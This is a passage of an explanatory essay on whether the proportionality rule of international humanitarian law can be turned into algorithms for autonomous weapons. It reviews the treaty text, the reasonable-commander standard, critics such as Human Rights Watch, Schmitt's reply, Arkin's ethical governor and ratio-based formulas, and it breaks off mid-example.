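# Can proportionality judgments in war be translated into algorithms?

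## What the proportionality rule asks a commander to decide

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight it. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but not every attack that will kill them. For example, an air force may bomb an arms depot even though its planners expect people in the next street to die, provided the attack meets certain other conditions. One of these is proportionality, which requires that the civilian harm the attacker expects not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. No treaty supplies a formula for "excessive", so the commander has to decide whether the expected harm is excessive.

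Lawyers have lived with that gap for about half a century. Engineers now face it too, because armed forces are giving more of targeting to software. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, gives a widely used definition of an autonomous weapon: one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors detect heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and it strikes when the signal fits a stored target profile. Mines meet this definition, so the technology can be crude and need not involve artificial intelligence. Most autonomous weapons in use today operate where there are no civilians, typically against missiles, radars or warships, so proportionality hardly comes up. The ICRC sees armed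 forces loosening those limits.

A decision-support system gives a human decision-maker estimates or recommendations and does not itself attack. It can estimate expected deaths and leave an officer to judge whether the attack is proportionate. An autonomous weapon striking in a town does not wait for an officer's decision, so either its software judges proportionality or somebody has to judge it before launch. Putting the judgment into software means formalising it, that is, restating the legal norm exactly enough for a computer to apply. Whether anyone can do that depends a good deal on what the judgment consists of.

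### The text of the rule

The rule appears twice in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Protocol I, which governments adopted in June 1977. Article 51(5)(b) classifies an attack as indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if the expected incidental harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian deaths, injuries and property damage all count as harm, whether singly or in combination. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "refrain from deciding to launch" it if they may expect it to cause such excessive harm.

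Article 51 classifies attacks, while Article 57 applies to people as they decide whether to attack. Both compare "expected" civilian harm with "anticipated" military advantage, so the commander must weigh two predictions that no one can confirm at the time of the decision. The military advantage must also be "concrete and direct", which excludes a vague hope that bombing will some day weaken the enemy's will to fight.

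Some important military powers, including the United States and Israel, never joined Protocol I. But according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the prohibition is now part of customary law, which binds armed groups as well as states, whether or not those states joined the treaty. States still disagree about the exact scope and phrasing of some of the surrounding duties.

### Three tasks in one sentence

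The single sentence in Article 51 contains three pieces of work, and they differ in kind.

The commander has to forecast the incidental harm, meaning the death or injury of civilians and the damage to civilian objects that an attack on a lawful target will cause. This is a factual prediction that depends on such things as how many people are in the building at that hour and whether a wall will hold. Armed forces call the result a collateral damage estimate. The estimate can be wrong, but better data can improve it, and after the strike someone can, at least in principle, compare it with the actual harm.

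The treaty does not specify whether a commander should treat three almost certain deaths the same as a one-in-ten chance that a basement shelter collapses and kills thirty people, although the expected number of deaths is three in both cases. It also does not provide a way to add a broken leg and a ruined bakery to a death, though its reference to a combination of harms requires the commander to consider them together.

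The commander also has to assess the military advantage. This too is partly a factual question about what the enemy would lose and how soon they could replace it. But the advantage of destroying something is the difference this makes to the fighting, which depends on the enemy's intentions and the commander's own plan. Destroying a bridge brings little advantage if nobody plans to cross it, and a sensor that can locate the bridge cannot detect those plans.

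The commander then has to judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Suppose two officers agree that a strike will kill three civilians and silence an enemy gun battery for six hours. They can still disagree about whether the strike is lawful, because deaths and hours of silence are measured in different units and the Protocol gives no way to convert one into the other. Nothing investigators find afterward will show which officer was mistaken. "Excessive in relation to" is also a looser test than "more than", and whoever applies it has to decide how much looser.

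These differences matter for software because success at one task is poor evidence of success at another. A program might predict blast damage better than any officer and still be no help in deciding whether three deaths are too many.

### Why nobody defined "excessive"

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance the facts that decide a case, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care, leaves the decision to judgment when the case arises. Protocol I contains both. Article 56 lets states mark dams and nuclear power stations with three bright orange circles on the same axis, a sign that a camera and a modest amount of code could detect. The proportionality norm is a standard, although it is usually called a rule. The entry on attacks in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law confirms that the law has no predetermined table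 from which a commander could calculate the answer.

An article about legal commentaries from the ICRC gives two general reasons for leaving treaty language vague. Vague terms keep interpretation flexible, and they secure the agreement of states that might otherwise refuse to sign. Both reasons also fit the proportionality rule fairly well. The rule has to cover both a mortar round and the bombing of a railway junction, and no single figure would suit both. States also had to agree on the wording in a long negotiation. The ICRC sent its drafts to governments in June 1973, and the diplomatic conference that turned them into treaties ran from 1974 to 1977.

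The best-known guide to what that conference produced is the Red Cross's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, edited by Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann (1987). Most of its authors had sat in the ICRC delegation, so they knew how the wording came about, but the book is a work of scholarship and does not bind states. The *Commentary* accepts that the provisions leave commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and says that applying them is above all a matter of "common sense and good faith". Lawyers still dispute what good faith is, particularly whether it is a state of mind or a way of deciding.

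The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law interprets the principle as a way to make armed forces work out, in each situation, where the limits lie. If that is right, the rule is left open so that the commander has to make that judgment, and a formula would remove it. If the rule is open mostly because the diplomats had to compromise, a state could adopt a formula for its own forces without defeating the rule's purpose. The rule's text is compatible with either view.

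### The reasonable commander

Unlimited discretion would excuse any commander who sincerely thought the deaths acceptable. Courts have therefore needed a standard that does not simply defer to the accused.

The usual reference for the proportionality test is the December 2003 judgment in which a trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a properly informed person in the attacker's position, making sensible use of what he knew, would have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), Rebecca Crootof, then a doctoral candidate in law at Yale, describes the same test by its common name, the "reasonable commander" standard. She adds that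 the commander who authorises the attack is responsible for the analysis, and the soldier who carries it out does not have to repeat it. Commanders have a great deal of discretion because the weighing is hard.

Under this test, a commander can break the law in good faith. One who truly believes that a single enemy rifleman justifies flattening a full apartment block has acted unlawfully, since no reasonable commander would agree. But if careful surveillance showed that a building was empty and a family had slipped in through a cellar, their deaths do not make the decision to attack unlawful.

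Scholars have argued over whether the standard for judging proportionality is objective, based on what a reasonable person would conclude, or subjective, based on what the commander actually thought. Ian Henderson and Kate Reece (2018), who traced the standard's history and its treatment in the courts, conclude that it is "objective but qualified". An outsider's assessment decides, but the outsider must judge as someone with a commander's training and experience would, under the same pressure and with the same incomplete reports.

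The standard refers to a hypothetical person, and a margin of judgment implies that two reasonable commanders could lawfully reach different decisions about the same strike. This complicates any attempt to formalise the judgment, because a programmer looking for the correct output may find a range of permissible ones. Experts differ on the empirical questions of how wide that range is and whether real officers agree enough to narrow it.

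### Knowing enough, and taking precautions first

Article 57 of Protocol I at least partly prevents a commander from meeting the standard of reasonable use of available information by choosing to have very little. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Anyone running the attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm will be excessive, so the duty to be informed continues after the decision to attack. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, target information needs constant updating, and legality depends on an honest evaluation of the facts known at the time of planning, not on hindsight.

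A high death toll does not prove that a strike violated the rule, though it may be a reason to ask what the planners knew and what they failed to look for. A researcher who uses casualty figures to label the bloodiest attacks "disproportionate" has measured the harm that occurred, while the rule concerns the harm the commander expected, weighed against the anticipated military advantage. A strike that happened to kill nobody may still have been unlawful when the commander ordered it.

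Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Feasibility depends on the situation, and the ICRC's online casebook includes the importance and urgency of the target among the relevant factors.

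These duties come before the weighing because the number of expected deaths depends partly on earlier choices about the hour, the weapon and the direction of approach. An Israeli military speaker, speaking in a personal capacity at a round table in Sanremo, said that planners can determine the expected harm only once they have applied the precautions, in remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021). If planners used a harm estimate made before those precautions, they would be testing the proportionality of the wrong attack.

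An attack can therefore pass the proportionality test and still be illegal. If a smaller bomb would have been equally effective and spared two lives, using the larger one breaches the duty of precaution, however valuable the target. A program that computed only whether harm was excessive would not detect this breach. Taking precautions is also closer to search than to classification, since someone has to think of the alternatives before anyone can compare them.

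### An ammunition truck

Suppose that an enemy ammunition truck stands beside an inhabited apartment block, and that a commander is considering an air strike on it.

Under Article 52(2) of Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck full of artillery shells would normally meet both conditions. The block is a civilian object, and the people in it are civilians. The planners check that the truck is what it appears to be. They ask whether it will soon drive on to open road, whether a smaller warhead would spare the building, whether they can warn the residents without also warning the driver, and whether another truck on the same supply run is in a less populated place. They must also account for the cargo, which may explode and bring down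 a wall that the warhead alone would have left standing. Suppose they choose the least harmful option that would still work, and they expect it to kill three civilians.

If the front is quiet and dozens of other trucks supply the same guns, losing this one might delay the enemy by an afternoon. A commander could well conclude that three deaths are excessive for that. The treaty does not settle the question, and another commander might hesitate longer before reaching the same conclusion.

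Now suppose that reliable intelligence points to an enemy offensive tomorrow and the truck is carrying shells for the opening bombardment. The forecast is still three deaths, but destroying the truck might now delay or weaken the assault, and a reasonable commander could find that those deaths are not excessive. The offensive also changes the precautions. Last week the planners could have waited for the truck to leave the street, but if they wait tonight, the shells may reach the guns. The date of the attack has changed both the advantage and the feasible alternatives, although a drone camera above the street would record the same picture in either case.

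Or suppose that the truck is empty, and that the commander knows it. A strike would destroy a vehicle and no ammunition. Three deaths would be very hard to justify for that, with or without an offensive tomorrow. If the enemy has plenty of trucks, destroying this one may not offer a definite military advantage at all, and then the attack is unlawful before anyone reaches the question of proportion. (With no shells to explode, the forecast might also drop below three. Holding it at three keeps the comparison clean.)

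In a harder version, the commander believes that the truck is full and orders the strike on the eve of the offensive. The strike kills three people, and the commander learns afterwards that the crew had unloaded the truck an hour earlier. If the belief was reasonable and the planners had done what they feasibly could to check it, the decision was lawful when the commander made it and remains so despite the outcome. If the planners could easily have watched drone footage of the unloading but didn't, the commander has a much weaker defence, because a reasonable commander would have wanted to see it. If word of the unloading arrives while the aircraft is still on its way, three deaths would now plainly be excessive, and Article 57(2)(b) requires those in charge to call the strike off.

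## The case that the judgment cannot be written as an algorithm

The commander in the truck example had to weigh three deaths against the value of a truckload of shells, and weigh them again each time the facts changed. Many lawyers and some computer scientists believe that no programmer could write instructions for this. The best-known statement of their view is *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It concluded that fully autonomous robots would be unable to meet the standards of IHL. Human Rights Watch has held that position ever since.

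These critics use at least four arguments, often in the same paragraph. They say that the rule has no unit of measure, that nobody can list the relevant circumstances in advance, that common sense cannot be put into written instructions, and that people who turn the judgment into software end up counting whatever is easy to count. Such an argument might show that no machine could ever judge proportionality, or only that nobody can get a machine to do so by writing out the steps, or only that the machines available at the time do it badly.

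The difference matters in practice because a permanent ban on grounds of incapacity requires the first conclusion, while a moratorium requires only the last. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. The organization's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which covers decision support but not autonomous weapons, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

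### No unit of measure

Some weapons already compare a target's shape and dimensions with a stored description and attack when enough features match. In *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, Wagner (2012), who then taught law at the University of Miami, expects machines to do this accurately for certain types of target because it is a mechanical comparison of quantities. He thinks proportionality is different because a weapon would have to value the military advantage, determine how much civilian loss is acceptable, and decide how the two relate in the case at hand. He finds no clear formula for any of these steps. He also quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. In 2000, the committee admitted that one cannot easily assess the value of innocent lives against the capture of a military objective.

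The roboticist Noel Sharkey had raised the same difficulty earlier. His *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) lists robots' inability to ensure a proportionate response as one of the two most serious ethical concerns about them. He has also complained that no known metric objectively measures disproportionate suffering. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit measures them.

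All of this seems right, but it doesn't follow that no program could make the judgment. A program only has to output a decision to strike or hold fire, and officers make that decision without any unit of measurement. Suppose an officer would accept three deaths to stop tomorrow's bombardment but would refuse thirty. The officer's answer changes somewhere between those numbers, even though the officer has never converted shells into lives and may be unable to say where the change comes. A program can also have a point at which its answer changes.

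Because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, no one can ever prove that programmers have set the threshold for "excessive" harm in the right place. Human Rights Watch says in its 2026 briefing that even ordinary testing of military AI is shaky, because formal methods are hard to apply to probabilistic systems and developers fall back on simulations and trials that give a partial picture. An engineer can compare a blast model with real craters, but even with a perfect simulation, testers could check a judgment that harm is "excessive" only against other people's opinions. Human commanders cannot prove their judgments correct either, so the lack of proof leaves open whether a machine's judgment is any good.

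It also means that somebody has to choose where the point goes, and Wagner asks whose judgment that will be. He retells a story about a general who watched two hours of video from another continent and then ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians inside. Insurgents had been openly carrying weapons in and out, and the general reasoned that this should have warned the civilians that the compound was now a target. Wagner considers that reading of the law debatable at the very least. Armed forces already choose whose judgment to trust when they promote generals, but one general's bad reading of the law does not normally affect every aircraft at once. If programmers took the general's view as their model, every weapon running the code would apply it.

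### Cases nobody foresaw

When a pilot flies the mission, a person can still decide about a particular truck on a particular night. Wagner points out that with a fully autonomous weapon, people have to make that decision in advance, when they program it. Human Rights Watch extends this concern to software that learns from data. Its 2025 report says, in discussing the policing of protests, that developers could neither pre-program nor train a system for every situation. Human Rights Watch also thinks it unlikely that a weapon in war could weigh civilian harm against military advantage in situations nobody had anticipated.

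One general rule can cover any number of situations, provided that it includes the facts that matter. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a strike can combine in more than a billion ways, too many for any team to write a verdict for each, but a program with a general rule doesn't need those verdicts, just as a pocket calculator doesn't need a list of sums. The number of situations is therefore less of an obstacle than a relevant fact for which the program has no variable.

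A program for the ammunition truck might take in the cargo, the distance to the front, the number of people in the apartment block and the number of other trucks on the route. If the gun crews waiting for the shells changed sides during the night and planned to fire on their former comrades, none of these inputs would change, yet destroying the truck would now hurt the attacker's own cause. The programmers can add a variable for defections once somebody has thought of them, but a commander who hears the news by radio can take it into account without having foreseen it.

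Michael Schmitt (2013), then chair of the international law department at the United States Naval War College, answered this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, within months of *Losing Humanity*. He conceded that algorithms would probably not account for every scenario. But he argued that human officers also face unexpected and confusing events when they must decide quickly, and that the law requires both officer and machine to be reasonable, not perfect. This refutes the simplest form of the argument, that a program cannot foresee everything. It does not fully answer the defection case, where the officer realises that something has changed and the program runs on as before.

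Wagner mentions a safeguard: when important information is lacking, the weapon could abort the mission or prompt a person for instructions. This works for gaps that the programmers expected. If the camera doesn't show what is inside a truck, the entry for cargo stays blank, which the program can easily detect. The safeguard fails in the defection case because the program has no entry for the relevant fact, so it cannot detect that the fact is missing.

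A cruder safeguard is to have the weapon hold fire in all but the simplest circumstances. The proportionality rule forbids some attacks but never requires one, so a weapon that hardly ever fires would hardly ever break it. The unqualified claim that such weapons could not comply with the rule is therefore too strong. In his more careful conclusion, Wagner allows that armed forces could lawfully use fully autonomous weapons where the target is remote and civilians are very unlikely to be present, but argues that this restriction would make them ineffective for the large majority of operations.

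The argument from unforeseen cases concerns how useful a lawful weapon could be. It applies most strongly to hand-written programs, because programmers must name every relevant fact. Whether a trained system would cope better with a defection than a hand-written one is an empirical question. Human Rights Watch may be right that it would not, but the fact that surprises happen is not enough to show this.

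### What common sense does

The Red Cross *Commentary* relies on commanders' common sense, and Sharkey objects that computers have none. The critics mean the background knowledge that a person uses to pick out which of the many visible facts matter.

Wagner adapts an example from work on robot ethics. Soldiers are about to search a home in a village after a false tip that insurgents are hiding there. The villagers carry the kirpan, a ceremonial dagger, for religious reasons. As the soldiers arrive, some boys wearing their daggers chase a ball toward the gate. Their father sees the danger and runs after them, screaming in a language the soldiers do not understand. A soldier would probably recognise a game and a frightened parent, but the sensor data alone would show armed figures approaching fast and an agitated man behind them.

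Wagner uses the scene to discuss how to tell civilians from fighters, but proportionality judgments depend on the same ability. A planner who sees a coffin carried into the apartment block beside the truck will expect mourners to fill the stairwell within the hour, probably without ever having read an instruction about funerals.

A programmer who tries to write this judgment as instructions has to use words that can be applied only with the understanding the instructions were supposed to replace. One instruction might be to raise the estimate of people present when there is a funeral. The program would then need a way to recognise a funeral, in a country where funerals may look nothing like those the programmer knows. For the boys at the gate, the instruction might be to disregard a blade that someone carries for religious reasons, unless that person is attacking, and to treat running as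 harmless if it is part of a game. The program would then need further instructions for recognising an attack and a game. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, has made a related point about the law itself, which is addressed to human beings and takes several layers of interpretation to apply.

Of the four arguments, this one is the most damaging to hand-written programs. It also explains why the defection was a problem. The commander understood, without being told, how a change of allegiance affects the value of a truckload of shells.

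The argument from common sense is weaker as a proof of impossibility. People acquire common sense without written instructions. If it cannot be written down, we have reason to doubt that programmers can write it down for a machine, but this gives no reason to think that a machine could not acquire it in some other way.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey calls for a prohibition on autonomous lethal targeting and blames part of the enthusiasm for it on misunderstandings about the limits of AI. He is more cautious than some of his allies about whether those limits are permanent, saying only that human-level discrimination, with adequate common sense, may prove computationally intractable. He expected machines to achieve only limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. That forecast now looks slow, since by 2026 Human Rights Watch itself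 was describing AI-enabled target recognition as one of the things shaping Russia's war against Ukraine.

More recent critics have had to address large language models, AI systems that are trained on vast amounts of text and can give judgments in words. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, Dorsey (2025), an international lawyer at Utrecht University, cites studies in which these models often missed subtle contextual meanings and did worse when compressed. The second finding could matter for any model small enough to run on a drone. Dorsey infers that such systems cannot technically replace context-sensitive human judgment, but the studies support a narrower conclusion about how well particular models performed in tests.

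### What gets counted

Dorsey's main argument is that working with numbers can distort people's judgment. She describes a "quantification fallacy", the mistaken assumption that the moral and legal complexity of war can be reduced to measurable inputs and outputs fit for rapid computation. Decision-makers who make this mistake focus on the variables they can quantify and treat the others as irrelevant because they are hard to measure. Dorsey traces the habit back to the American war in Vietnam, and she thinks AI reinforces it and adds speed and scale.

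In a proportionality assessment, planners would use deaths as the measure of harm because they have a forecast of deaths. The assessment would then omit mental harm, displacement, lost livelihoods and damage to cultural or environmental assets, which the forecast doesn't cover. Dorsey adds that existing damage models often leave out secondary explosions and knock-on effects. In the truck example, such a model would miss the danger from the cargo.

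The forecast then affects the commander's own judgment. Dorsey expects commanders to start from the computer's number and stay too close to it even when new information points elsewhere, an effect psychologists call anchoring. She also expects them to trust the output too readily and to lose the skill of judging without it. Some of her evidence comes from outside the military, including a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after they had worked with AI support. Human Rights Watch also warned in 2026 that statistical inference was replacing the qualitative judgments that the law demands.

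None of this shows that software must leave these harms out. People can count the displaced, and they can estimate how many patients depend on the power line that runs past a target. A developer who leaves out both figures has chosen to do so. Dorsey herself recommends more measurement. She wants armed forces to measure the same elements of civilian harm before and after each strike and to learn from the difference. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) also accepts that decision-support tools can help prevent violations of the law in some cases.

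Some of the omissions may also have a legal cause. Since the rule also covers injury and property damage, a program that counts only the dead is incomplete. It is less clear whether "injury" includes mental harm or displacement. Dorsey, other scholars and civil society groups read the word broadly, but they have had to argue for that reading. An army that rejects it would leave out displacement even if people made the assessment without a program.

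Dorsey expects reliance on numbers to make planners give deaths too little weight, because everyone can come to regard the number of deaths that headquarters permits as normal. The opposite error is also plausible. Military advantage is usually harder to quantify than deaths, so a planner who trusted only numbers might give the deaths too much weight and cancel strikes that the law would allow. Only the record of armed forces that have used such numbers can show which error is more likely.

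The quantification fallacy, then, describes a tendency of present systems and of the organisations that use them. It is still a serious problem, and in one respect it is worse when the weapon is autonomous. A commander who sees a forecast of three deaths can also consider the power line that the forecast omits. If the weapon computes the forecast and acts on it, nobody can account for what the developers left out.

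### Schmitt's reply and the critics' answer

Schmitt also argued more broadly that *Losing Humanity* mistook the limits of the technology of its day for permanent ones. He wrote that some of Human Rights Watch's legal analysis ignored likely developments, and he called the proposed ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon of the kind it feared had gone beyond the design stage. A ban would also rule out any such weapon that turned out to spare civilians. He further argued that the report confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it. Similarly, a weapon that cannot judge proportionality might be unlawful to use in a city but lawful to use in an empty desert.

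Schmitt divided the proportionality judgment into two tasks, estimating collateral damage and assessing military advantage. Armed forces already base their collateral damage estimates on the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside them. Schmitt saw no reason why an autonomous weapon could not run a similar analysis, usually with results at least as reliable. But he thought programmers were unlikely to be able to give machines a robust way to assess military advantage in the near future, so he conceded a good part of the critics' case for the time being.

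Schmitt then proposed a way round the difficulty, in which a person would decide beforehand on the maximum civilian harm allowed in, say, a strike on a tank. The figure would have to be very conservative, and operators would adjust it as the war went on. Software could raise it somewhat on finding a concentration of tanks, which poses a greater threat than a single tank, or change it depending on whether the tank was heading toward the front or away from it. Schmitt admitted that setting the figure would be very subjective, but commanders' own assessments are subjective too. Under this proposal a person still judges what harm is excessive, and the machine applies that judgment and adjusts it within limits that people have set, so the proposal does not show that a machine can make the judgment itself.

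His charge about technology fits some critics better than others. Wagner wrote that his conclusion held "at least at this stage", and suggested only that the limits might last beyond the foreseeable future. *Losing Humanity* made the bolder claim that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes people use to assess proportionality.

Human Rights Watch accepts in its 2025 report that autonomous weapons will get better at processing complex information, but still finds it "implausible" that they could ever carry out the tasks that the right to life demands in peace or war. It describes many of its concerns as "intrinsic and immutable" because more computing power would not supply the human reason and reflection that judgment takes, or emotions such as compassion, which help to restrain people from killing.

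Events since 2013 have not settled the dispute. The machines early critics had in mind are long out of date. According to Human Rights Watch's 2026 briefing, American forces reportedly used a targeting system with a built-in language model to identify priority targets in Iran that year and help choose munitions. But an army's use of a system is poor evidence that the system judges well. One of Schmitt's reassurances has also weakened. He cited a Pentagon directive requiring weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Defense Department memo in January apparently removed that requirement.

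Commanders may well reach their verdicts through reflection and compassion, but the critics' answer is incomplete because nobody has shown that a machine without either could not reach the same verdicts another way. How a verdict is reached hardly seems to matter under the reasonable commander test. Human Rights Watch would have a stronger argument if the law required the reflection itself, from someone who understands what a death is. Software could not then meet the requirement however much it improved, but the reason would be the meaning of good faith, on which engineers have no special authority.

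## The case that it can be written as explicit rules and formulas

A few engineers and lawyers have tried the most direct approach, writing down the steps a machine should follow to judge proportionality correctly. They generally accept that commanders don't work from formulas. But a machine needs something like one, and a written procedure has at least one advantage over a commander's instinct, since other people can read it and object.

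Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is convinced that robots can behave better in war than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. His *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report by the Surgeon General's Office on American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% of them reported mistreating civilians, and only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Arkin thinks robots can do better partly because a robot has no need to protect itself and can hold fire when a target is uncertain.

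These are good reasons to expect fewer crimes of anger and panic, but they have little bearing on proportionality. A marine who kicks a civilian hasn't misjudged how many civilian deaths destroying an ammunition truck would justify. Arkin needed a procedure for making that judgment, and he called his first steps towards one "very preliminary".

### The ethical governor

In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues described a prototype called the ethical governor, named after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The prototype sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons. It can block the attack or change the weapon and the point of release, but it cannot start an attack.

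The governor turns sensor data and mission information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then checks these against two sets of rules, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. The obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, come only from the rules of engagement. The weapon can fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so by default the robot carries on with its mission without shooting.

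In one simulated test, an armed drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the strike under a rule prohibiting attacks near cultural landmarks, without weighing anything. The coded rule is stricter than the law it comes from, which protects the landmark but not every soldier near it. The funeral itself does not affect the decision, because Arkin's team lists statements about the cemetery and the gathering of troops but none about mourners. This rule would therefore not have stopped a strike on the same soldiers in a funeral procession on an open road.

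The software considers proportionality only after an attack has passed these checks. It starts with the most effective weapon for the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would work. It discards positions that would break a prohibition and estimates the "carnage" for the rest, meaning casualties and damage to buildings. It then selects the position with the least carnage and looks up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. If it is, the drone attacks. If not, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, the drone holds fire.

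The lookup uses this table:

| Military necessity of the target | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 4 | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |

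A second simulation applies the table. The drone, carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs, finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment block to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The mission area contains no known high-priority targets, so the convoy has a military necessity of 2. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the drone has orders to engage convoys.

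The software tries the bomb first because, in the sample weapon data, it has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20% for a Hellfire. It rejects any release position from which the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment block, and eventually finds one that spares both. The people in the taxi may die, but the software classes this as low collateral damage, which row 2 permits, so the drone is allowed to drop the bomb.

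Nearly all of the computing here goes into finding the least harmful release position. That is part of the duty of precaution, and it is mostly geometry, so a computer may well do it better than a planner. But the search stops at the first weapon that passes, so in the convoy case it never checks whether a Hellfire could have spared the taxi. A missile that usually fails may not be a real alternative to the bomb, but someone ought to compare them.

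Whether the program treats the deaths in the taxi as excessive depends on one cell of the table. If the designers had entered "forbidden" there, the program would have rejected this release position given the same sensor data. The designers chose the table's values themselves and describe them as purely hypothetical. The simulation therefore showed that software can follow a table, but it did not test whether a reasonable commander would accept this one.

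A commander might well disagree with the table. Rows 3 and 4 are identical, and the table doesn't specify how many deaths separate "low" from "medium". Row 5 permits everything, so once a planner has graded a target 5, no number of civilian deaths would make an attack on it excessive, although the treaty contains no such exemption.

Someone also has to set the grade. An ammunition truck might be a 2 on a quiet front and a 4 just before an offensive, and a person who knew about the offensive would have to change the number.

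Arkin never presented these values as the right ones, but putting them in a table has some merit. Lawyers can argue about row 5 before anyone has died because of it, which they can't do when a general watches a video feed and gives an order.

### A ratio and a limit

A lawyer and two computer scientists in Amsterdam and The Hague later proposed replacing the table with a division. For Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), an attack is lawful if

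IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is the incidental harm expected, MA is the military advantage anticipated, and p is the highest ratio that is not excessive. They started from the procedure that NATO commanders follow when they plan a strike and wrote formulas for three of the legal tests in it: the choice between targets that offer a similar advantage, proportionality, and the duty to minimise harm. Their aim was to show that this can be done as a matter of programming. They made no claim that anyone could yet build all the parts.

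In this design, the numbers in the formula come from human annotators, who look at possible results of an attack and score each for how far it serves a value such as military advantage or the lives of civilians. A program learns from these scores to rate results it has not seen. It then multiplies each score by the probability of that result and adds up the products to get the expected harm and the expected advantage.

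Kwik and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit so that investigators can check them afterwards, but they allow the scoring to use neural networks, which are much harder to explain. This puts the transparency where it is least useful. An investigator could confirm that the program divided three by four and compared the result with p, but might never find out why the truck scored a four. A year later, the same team similarly wrote in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) that evaluating harm and advantage is the key difficulty, and that balancing them is the easier part.

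Taking an average also settles whether an attack certain to kill three people counts the same as one with a one-in-ten chance of killing thirty, which the treaty leaves open. The formula treats the two attacks alike if the annotators score harm in proportion to the number of deaths, but it treats the second as worse if they score thirty deaths as more than ten times as bad as three. The 2023 version also ignores outcomes whose probability falls below a cut-off, so an army that set the cut-off above one in ten would leave the thirty deaths out of the calculation.

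The 2022 paper applies the same ratio to the duty to minimise harm, so the program selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose one option would kill two civilians for an advantage of 1, and another would kill three for an advantage of 2. The ratios are 2 and 1.5, so the program selects the second option, which kills more people. A commander may sometimes be entitled to make that choice, because the law requires only feasible precautions, but it is odd for a rule about minimising harm to produce it automatically.

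Formulas at least make mistakes easy to find. The 2023 version replaces the harm score with a score for civilian welfare, which goes up as harm goes down. An attack passes if its military advantage is no greater than p times the welfare score. If p is 1 and the welfare score is 3, a strike with an advantage of 2 passes and an equally harmful strike with an advantage of 4 fails, so the formula classifies the more useful attack as unlawful. This is almost certainly a slip, since the surrounding text describes the ordinary rule. A reader can catch it by working through an example by hand, whereas the same error inside a trained network might go unnoticed for a long time.

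Neither the authors nor the treaty sets a value for p. Armed forces have casualty thresholds, but those determine who has to approve a strike and are not ratios of harm to advantage. A state could pick a value for its own forces, and a lenient enough value would permit almost any attack. But if reasonable commanders can differ, there may be a range of acceptable values, and a careful state could choose one near the strict end. This works only if a given p is equally strict from one attack to the next, which depends on the units in which the state measures advantage.

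### Why the ratio depends on the scale

Suppose officers can rank targets by military advantage, which seems a modest requirement. Attack A has rank 1 and one expected death, and attack B has rank 2 and four expected deaths. The ratios of expected deaths to rank are 1 and 2, so a limit of p = 1.5 permits A and forbids B.

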